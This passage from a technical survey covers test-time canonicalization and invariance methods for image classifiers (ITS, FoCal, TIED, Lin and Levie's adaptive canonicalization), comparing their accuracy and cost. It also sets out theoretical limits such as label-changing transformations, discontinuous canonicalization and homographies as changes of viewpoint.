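The searches and averaging use almost the same number of images, so most of the difference in accuracy comes from the energy. The classifier's logits are almost useless for choosing the angle here. Averaging is much more accurate and needs neither an energy nor stored training data. The distance score beats averaging by almost six points, but it needs stored features from tens of thousands of ImageNet training images, and those features must keep some spatial layout. When Lindner and colleagues averaged each feature over the whole image instead of over a coarse 3x3 grid, accuracy fell to 57.8%.

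Schmidt and Stober also tested ITS on SI-Score, including the sets that vary object size or position. Each cell gives accuracy without and with ITS.

| Network | Rotation | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 38.8 → 49.0 | 54.9 → 55.1 | 33.3 → 29.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 25.1 → 34.4 | 35.7 → 36.9 | 15.7 → 11.4 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 42.4 → 54.7 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 32.1 → 31.6 |

ITS raises accuracy on rotated images by 9 to 12 points, but for ViT-B/16 this is no better than averaging over 16 angles, which reached 49.5% in Lindner and colleagues' test. ITS helps little with changes in size and lowers accuracy with changes in position. A search that can shift and enlarge the picture may settle on something in the background. In one of Schmidt and Stober's examples, a slice of pizza lies in front of a lake. One candidate was labelled "lakeside" from start to finish, while the other went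 from the correct label, "pizza", to "drilling platform".

ITS also beat a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on rotated and rescaled photographs, which scored only 41.0% on rotation. That network is a weak baseline, however. Its accuracy on the size test fell from 54.9% to 45.3% after fine-tuning, even though the training included changes of scale, so the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the network more generally.

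SI-Score rotates the object but leaves the background upright, so rotating the image to make the object upright tilts the background. It therefore models a toppled object better than it models a tilted camera.

All the methods in these comparisons keep the classifier's weights fixed at test time. Schmidt and Stober discuss methods that update the weights, such as entropy minimisation, but don't test them against ITS. Their results therefore give no basis for choosing between the two approaches on rotated images.

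### Rotated ImageNet photographs

Singhal and colleagues rotated whole ImageNet photographs by random multiples of 45° and applied FoCal, using CLIP and Stable Diffusion to compute its energies. The last column gives the accuracy when the program is given the true angle and undoes the rotation.

| Classifier | Upright | Rotated | Upright, FoCal | Rotated, FoCal | Rotated, angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
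| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| ViT | 79.4 | 58.8 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 67.0 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

Cropped corners lower accuracy by only about two points, as the last column shows. The rest of FoCal's shortfall comes from choosing the wrong angle. These errors reduce CLIP's accuracy least, presumably because it is most robust to images that are still tilted.

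The loss on upright photographs is substantial for the other two networks. Whether FoCal is worth using all the time depends on how many of the incoming pictures are rotated. If a share s of them arrives at one of the eight angles at random and the rest arrive upright, FoCal raises overall accuracy only if

```
s · gain  >  (1 − s) · loss,      that is,      s  >  loss / (loss + gain)
```

With ResNet-50, FoCal gains 13.4 points on rotated pictures and loses 8.9 on upright ones, so at least 40% of the pictures must be rotated for the gain to offset the loss. The threshold is 35% for ViT and 22% for CLIP. For LieLAC on MNIST and affNIST, it is about 2%. Most photographs are upright in ordinary use, so FoCal needs a reliable way to leave upright ones unchanged, such as the comparison with two quarter turns described earlier.

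FoCal beat the trained canonicalizers of Mondal and colleagues on all three networks, by 3.2 to 10.7 points on rotated photographs. This comparison favored FoCal because those canonicalizers had trained on smaller datasets and not on ImageNet. But FoCal also matched or beat them on rotated versions of the datasets they had trained on. On rotated CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 reached 95.6% accuracy with FoCal, 95.1% with the trained canonicalizer, and 95.9% when the angle was known.

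The comparison with augmentation is closer. Singhal and colleagues list 90.1% for an augmented network on rotated CIFAR-10 images, but in Mondal and colleagues' own tests, a network trained on exactly the eight test rotations reached 94.4%. In a small experiment with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, augmentation alone gave 72%, FoCal alone 72.1% and the two together 73.2%. FoCal therefore seems to make a network about as robust as augmentation does, without retraining.

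### New viewpoints of solid objects

The most striking gains in the FoCal paper are on changes of viewpoint, which lie outside the affine and projective groups. Singhal and colleagues took frames from videos of everyday objects and generated other views with TRELLIS, a model that builds a three-dimensional object from a picture. They kept only frames for which the classifier gave the correct class a probability below 0.3.

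| Picture given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| original frame | 5.7 |
| frame turned by a random angle | 38.8 |
| one fixed view from TRELLIS | 45.9 |
| view chosen by FoCal | 49.5 |

FoCal raises accuracy by 43.8 points over the original frames, but rotating the frames by a random angle already raises it by 33.1. Random rotation would not normally help recognition, but it does here because Singhal and colleagues selected frames on which the classifier did badly, so almost any change to the picture gives it another chance to classify it correctly. They suggest that this selection may favour unusually misleading frames. Using FoCal to choose the view adds 3.6 points over TRELLIS with a fixed view.

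A test on rendered objects suggests that selecting low-energy views and averaging their predictions can work better than either alone. The single lowest-energy view gave 79.5% accuracy, averaging over the ten lowest-energy views gave 84.5%, and averaging over ten random views gave 76.4%. Selecting by energy removes views in which the classifier is unreliable, and averaging makes the result depend less on any one remaining view.

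### Time and computation

Kim and colleagues report how long each search took on a single A6000 graphics processor. Dividing their totals for affNIST by the 10,000 test images gives these times in seconds per image:

| Search | Classifier's confidence | Autoencoder energy |
|---|---|---|
| ITS | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| TIED | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| LieLAC | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Langevin | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| FoCal | 2.5 | 2.5 |

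These are averages over a whole test set, and a program that processes many images together can have a low average even if a single image takes longer. Bayesian optimisation is slowest because it needs each result before it can choose the next transformation to test, whereas TIED can run its 64 attempts in parallel.

Lindner and colleagues' search is much faster. On an RTX 5080, 60 evaluations took about 1.2 milliseconds for a digit or letter and 6 milliseconds for a sketch. The distance scores that worked best took 26% longer than logit energy on MNIST and 32% longer on EMNIST, but only 6% longer on the sketches, where the classifier is slower. The stored features also increased the MNIST model's memory use from 19 to 230 megabytes. Lindner and colleagues warn that 60 evaluations may still be too many for real-time use.

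For ITS, Schmidt and Stober averaged each image's energy over 50 passes through the network with random neurons switched off, so the 119-image search described earlier would take 5,950 passes. On transformed clothing images, averaging over ten passes instead of one raised accuracy by 9.5 points, and going from ten to 50 added only 1.4.

FoCal examines fewer candidates but uses much larger networks. Each candidate needs one pass through CLIP and 5 to 10 through Stable Diffusion, so eight rotations take 48 to 88 passes. A continuous search with 50 to 100 candidates takes 300 to 1,100 passes.

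More computation improves accuracy only up to a point. Kim and colleagues varied the number of steps in TIED and the number of random transformations used for each score estimate. The table gives some of their results on affNIST with the classifier's confidence. The gradient counts include the 64 attempts per image.

| Steps | Transformations per estimate | Energy gradients per image | Accuracy |
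|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 640 | 75.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 2,560 | 80.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 6,400 | 82.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 64,000 | 83.8 |

Even the setting that uses the least computation beats the other four searches with the same energy. Ten times the standard amount of computation adds only 1.2 points, while replacing the classifier's confidence with the autoencoder energy adds 14. The remaining errors therefore come mostly from poses that the classifier wrongly scores best, which a longer search can't correct.

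Test-time alignment takes extra time for every image, whereas retraining is done once. Kim and colleagues report that affConv or homConv takes 36 hours to train. At 0.30 seconds per image, TIED would straighten 432,000 digits in that time. Searching at test time makes most sense when there are few images to classify or the model can't be retrained.

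## Which limits apply to every method that relies on invariance?

An invariant classifier can't distinguish two images if a transformation turns one into the other, even when their labels differ. Better training or a longer search can't change this, restore pixels lost in a crop, or make a homography describe the far side of a solid object. For many groups, canonicalization must also be discontinuous, so a tiny change to some images causes a large change in the classifier's input.

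### When the transformation changes the label

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, derive the lowest error that an invariant classifier can have. It gives a whole orbit one label, so the best it can do is choose the orbit's most common label and get the rest wrong:

```
error  ≥  Σ (share of all images that are in the orbit but lack its most common label)
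          summing over all orbits
```

Suppose that ten printed digits are equally common and that an upside-down 6 is identical to a 9. A rotation-invariant classifier must give both the same label, so it gets at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong. These make up 20% of the images, so its error is at least 10%.

Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that is invariant to quarter turns and reflections. The table shows both networks' accuracy on upright digits.

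| Digits | Ordinary | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| printed, all | 96.6 | 92.5 |
| printed 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| printed 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 |
| handwritten, all | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| handwritten 2 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| handwritten 6 | 98.0 | 93.7 |

The invariant network slightly exceeds the supposed maximum of 90% on printed digits, probably because an upside-down 9 doesn't exactly match a 6 in some fonts. Handwritten 6s and 9s differ more, so the loss of accuracy is smaller. Accuracy falls most on the handwritten 2 because its mirror image resembles a 5. Invariance to rotation alone wouldn't cause this confusion.

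Canonicalization has the same problem. A 6 looks like a typical digit both upright and upside down, so both poses have low energy, and quirks of the handwriting determine which one the search picks.

Invariance can reduce performance even when it doesn't force inputs with different labels to get the same output. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated robot that had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. One network was equivariant to left-right mirroring, so it could tell the two sides apart only by subtle differences in their shades of grey. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network, which could use position directly.

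### Partial invariance

One reply is to make the classifier invariant only as far as the label allows, and to let this range differ between images. Singhal, Esteves and colleagues, in *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (2023), train a second network that reads the image x and outputs a probability distribution q over transformations. The classifier f then averages its predictions over transformations drawn from q:

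```
prediction        average of f(g·x) over g drawn from q(g | x)
loss for q        classification loss  −  α · entropy of q
```

The entropy term rewards a wide distribution q, and the classification loss penalises transformations that lead to errors. Without the entropy term, q would collapse to the single transformation with the lowest loss.

When trained on the digits 0, 1, 5, 6 and 9, the system learned to rotate 0, 1 and 5 through the full circle, but 6 and 9 only by about 90° in either direction. Augerino, an earlier method that uses one range for the whole dataset, learned a much narrower range for all five digits.

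The distribution also has to depend on the image's pose. If 6s can appear at any angle from −90° to 90°, q should cover turns from −90° to 90° for an upright 6 and from −170° to 10° for a 6 that arrives at 80°, so that the classifier receives the same set of poses in both cases. A range shared by all images can't do this. An image at 89° can turn only one degree further before its label changes, and Augerino's shared range shrank to zero on a toy dataset of this kind.

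Singhal and colleagues prove that, when an image is transformed, the predicted probability of a class changes by at most 2·(M − m)·TV. M and m are the highest and lowest probabilities the classifier gives the class over the relevant poses. TV, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the distribution of poses shown to the classifier changes. If the probabilities range from 0.6 to 0.9 and TV is 0.1, the prediction changes by at most 0.06. The proof adds the parameters of successive transformations, which is correct for angles but not for affine maps, which don't commute in general.

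On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the method reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for Augerino and 74.1% for a baseline without learned transformations. It still failed on large, unexpected rotations until the researchers added a search that repeatedly moves the image by the average predicted transformation. For digits, this search would make 6 and 9 ambiguous again, because the nearest familiar pose for an upside-down 6 is an upright 9.

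Partial invariance also loses the group structure, as does any bounded range of transformations, so the exact proofs for equivariant layers and canonicalization no longer apply. If an upside-down 6 is identical to a 9, only context, such as other characters on the page, can determine the label.

### Why pixel images don't form exact orbits

Halving a row of pixels by averaging neighbours turns both 0 1 0 1 and 1 0 1 0 into ½ ½, so the result doesn't show which row it came from. If two pictures with different labels shrink to the same pixels, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

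Cropping causes a different loss. In theory, doubling an image's width and height and then halving them leaves it unchanged, as does halving and then doubling. On a 28 by 28 grid, doubling first pushes everything except the central 14 by 14 pixels out of the frame. Halving first keeps the whole picture but reduces it to 14 by 14 averages. Either order reduces the original 784 values to 196, and the two sets of 196 differ.

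Enlarging a digit can push part of it out of the frame, and a search that shrinks the digit back to its proper size recovers only the part that stayed inside. The same problem affects equivariant networks, and Shumaylov and colleagues call the mismatch between continuous groups and pixel grids a major issue for group convolutions. Quarter turns of a square image are an exception because they map the pixel grid exactly onto itself.

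These losses are often small. When the ImageNet photographs were rotated by multiples of 45° and then turned back by the known angle, accuracy was only about two points lower than on upright pictures. A larger canvas prevents cropping, as in affNIST, and a higher resolution leaves more detail after shrinking.

Perspective adds a problem of its own. Every homography that isn't affine sends a line of the plane to infinity, namely the line where w = 0. For the map with w = 0.05x + 1, this is the line x = −20. Points on either side of it fly apart:

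| x | w | New position x / w |
|---|---|---|
| −19 | 0.05 | −380 |
| −21 | −0.05 | 420 |

If the line crosses the picture, the map splits the picture in two. Programs therefore have to use only homographies whose line stays outside the frame, but these don't form a group. For example, in a frame that runs from −14 to 14, the map above is safe, but applying it twice is equivalent to a single map with w = 0.1x + 1, whose line, x = −10, runs through the frame. Applying the map in two separate steps avoids the split only because the first step pushes everything left of about −8 out of the frame.

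### Orbits without a minimum or an average

Energy minimisation assumes that each orbit contains an image with the lowest energy. Shumaylov and colleagues give a simple example in which none exists. Let the "images" be points in the plane, let the group consist of all scalings by a positive factor t, and let the energy be the squared distance from the origin. The orbit of (3, 4) is the ray from the origin through that point, without the origin itself:

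| t | Point | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 25 |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.0025 |

The energy can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, because no positive factor scales the point to the origin. A search with a fixed number of steps stops at a position along the ray that depends on where it started.

A standard safeguard requires the energy to grow without limit far from the origin, which keeps the search for a minimum from diverging. It does not help in this example, because the energy already meets that condition. Shumaylov and colleagues instead add to each orbit the points that it approaches. A minimum then exists and the system is invariant, but in this example every point has the origin as its canonical form, so the classifier cannot tell them apart.

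A digit shrinking on an unlimited black canvas approaches a completely black image. If a classifier's scores change continuously with the image and are exactly the same at every size, every digit must get the same scores as the black canvas, so the classifier cannot distinguish digits. An exactly scale-invariant classifier that does distinguish them must therefore be discontinuous at the black image. This discontinuity is harmless as long as digits stay much larger than a pixel, which is a good reason to limit the range of scaling.

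A method can't average uniformly over a whole group of infinite volume, such as the group of all scalings, because such a group has no uniform distribution. Averaging over a bounded range is possible but breaks the invariance. Suppose a program averages over scale factors between ½ and 2, uniformly in the logarithm of the factor. For a digit at twice its usual size, the average covers one to four times the usual size instead of half to twice, so the two ranges share only half their length on the logarithmic scale. Averaging over all rotations does preserve invariance, because rotations form a compact group, and every compact group has exactly one uniform distribution.

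### Why canonicalization has to jump

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that for rotations of two or more labelled points in the plane, no canonicalization is continuous. One obvious rule is to rotate the points until the first one lies on the positive horizontal axis:

| First point | Second point | Second point after canonicalization |
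|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| (−0.01, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, −5) |

Moving the first point by 0.02 moves the canonical position of the second by 10. If the rule aligns the farthest point instead, the canonical form jumps when two points are almost equally far away and a small change makes the other one the farthest. By the theorem, every rule has a jump somewhere.

The theorem concerns points, but it extends to ideal images. For example, a picture might show a disc surrounded by a ring, each shaded evenly from dark on one side to light on the other. Two arrows can represent the direction and strength of the two shadings, and rotating the picture rotates both arrows and the points at their tips. A continuous canonicalization for images would therefore also give one for pairs of points, which the theorem rules out.

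Their proof for finite groups is easy to picture with quarter turns. Suppose a photograph fades slowly into a copy of itself turned by 90°, and the canonicalizer applies one of four corrections at each stage. The last correction must differ from the first by a quarter turn, so the correction has to change somewhere along the way. At that point, an arbitrarily small step in the fade turns the canonical image by at least 90°.

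An attacker can exploit such a jump. Suppose a 6 has an energy of 2.00 upright and 2.01 upside down. A slight change to the pixels that raises the first energy to 2.02 makes the program pass the digit to the classifier upside down. Even a proof that the classifier withstands small pixel changes gives no protection, because its input has now changed much more than that. A classifier that gives both poses the same label would be unaffected. Dym and colleagues confirmed a jump in a trained canonicalizer for three-dimensional point clouds, near a cloud whose points all lie on one line. The theorem doesn't determine how often ordinary images come close to a jump, which matters more in practice than whether one exists.

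Averaging a continuous classifier over all rotations keeps its output continuous, but the average includes poses in which the classifier is unreliable. Averaging with equal weights over a few poses chosen for each image can still make the output jump. Dym and colleagues prove that, for rotations of the plane, no finite number of equally weighted poses always prevents such jumps. For quarter turns of images, their result for finite groups implies that only averaging over all four turns always prevents them.

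Their solution is a weighted frame, which gives each pose a weight that falls to zero before the pose becomes ambiguous. For points in the plane, rotating each point onto the positive horizontal axis gives one pose, whose weight depends on that point's distance from the origin relative to the farthest point's. Suppose the weight rises linearly from 0 at half the greatest distance to 1 at the full distance, and the weights are then scaled to sum to 1. Two points at distances 5 and 4 then have weights of 0.625 and 0.375. As the second point moves inwards, its weight falls smoothly and reaches zero at distance 2.5, before the point reaches the origin, where its direction is undefined.

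Weighted frames preserve continuity but need extra passes through the classifier. Dym and colleagues turned MNIST digits into clouds of 100 points in random order and made a small network invariant to the order. Sorting the points from left to right, a discontinuous canonicalization, gave 85.6% accuracy. The better of two weighted frames gave 74.2% with one random sample per digit, 85.9% with five and 88.7% with 25. Continuity therefore seems to help, but the gain of three points over sorting took 25 times as many passes. The experiment tested reordering, not rotation.

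Shumaylov and colleagues extend weighted averages to groups that aren't compact. They also show that energy minimisation is continuous only if the set of lowest-energy images changes continuously with the input. This condition fails when the minimum switches between two different poses, and the chosen pose then jumps. Weighting the poses in proportion to exp(−E) would avoid the jump when there are finitely many poses. In the attack on the 6, the weight of the upright pose would change by only half a percentage point. Kim and colleagues define a distribution of this kind for TIED, but the program keeps only the lowest-energy result, so its output can still jump.

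*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, by Lin and Levie, avoids the jump without averaging. Each class has its own search, which looks for the pose with the highest score for that class:

```
score for class y  =  max f_y(g·x)  over all allowed g
```

The chosen pose can still jump, but the score doesn't:

| Image | "7" in pose A | "7" in pose B | Chosen pose | Final score |
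|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.80 | 0.79 | A | 0.80 |
| slightly changed | 0.79 | 0.80 | B | 0.80 |

If a small change to the image alters the score by at most 0.01 in every pose, it alters the maximum score over all poses by at most 0.01. The proof assumes that a maximum exists, which is certain for rotations but not for the affine or projective group unless one limits the range of transformations. Lin and Levie also train the network together with the search, so that it learns not to give high scores in wrong poses, whereas a fixed classifier has had no such training.

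On randomly rotated point clouds of 40 kinds of object, their method reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for an equivariant network, 90.0% for a learned canonicalizer and 89.0% for augmentation. They tested it on point clouds and graphs, but not on photographs. The method doesn't resolve ambiguous labels, because a 6 can score highly as a "6" in one pose and as a "9" in another.

### When a homography describes a new viewpoint

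A homography describes a real change of viewpoint if and only if the scene is flat or the camera rotates in place. Brynte, Bökman and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rigidity Preserving Image Transformations and Equivariance in Perspective* that when the depth of the scene is unknown, rotation is the only camera motion that corresponds to a transformation of the image.

The reason is that a camera records direction but not distance. A point X units to the side and Z units in front of it appears at the horizontal position X/Z. The points (X, Z) = (1, 2) and (2, 4) therefore both appear at 0.5. If the camera moves one unit to the left, each X grows by 1:

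| Point | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| near | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 |
| far | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

A transformation of the image would have to send the pixel at 0.5 to 1 or to 0.75, depending on which scene point it shows. Turning the camera causes no such conflict, because two points in the same direction from the camera still share a direction after the turn.

Every convolution has shift symmetry built in, but Brynte and colleagues show that a camera movement shifts the image exactly only if the scene, apart from isolated lines and curves, is a flat surface parallel to the image. Shifts are still a good approximation near the centre of the image, especially with a narrow field of view.

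Camera turns have only three parameters, so a classifier of ordinary photographs doesn't need invariance to all eight parameters of a homography to handle them. But a classifier that is exactly invariant to tilts and sideways turns must also be invariant to rotation within the picture, because tilts and sideways turns can be combined to produce that rotation. For example, tilting the camera up by 90°, turning it sideways by 30° and tilting it back has the same effect as rotating the picture by 30° about its centre. Brynte and colleagues point out that a self-driving car with this invariance couldn't distinguish a speed limit of 90 from one of "06". They propose networks that handle tilts and sideways turns only approximately and remain sensitive to rotation.

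If the depth is known, a program can calculate how the visible surfaces would look from another viewpoint, but not what the hidden surfaces look like. A cup with its handle turned away can look exactly like a beaker, and no classifier can be right about both from that view, just as none can be right about a 6 and a 9 that look identical. A generative model can supply other views, as in the FoCal method of Singhal and colleagues, but any handle it shows or omits is a guess. Classifiers also lose much of their accuracy on unusual poses that hide nothing important.

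### Choosing the group in advance

All these methods, like data augmentation, need someone to specify the transformations beforehand. Lindner and colleagues explicitly assume that the group contains whatever transformation the image has undergone. If the group contains only rotations, a search over it can't straighten a sheared digit. If the group is too large, more images with different labels become transformed versions of each other, and a search finds more wrong poses with low energy.

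Learning can narrow the choice of transformations. Singhal and Esteves's system for partial invariance started with all six affine parameters free and, on a toy dataset of rotated pictures, learned to produce almost pure rotations. *Symmetry Fingerprinting with Geometric Learnable Invariants Transformers* (2026) uses five invariants to distinguish between symmetry groups built from shifts, rotations, uniform scalings and area-preserving maps. Both methods select from a family of affine maps fixed in advance, so neither could discover a transformation outside it, such as the way a page curls.
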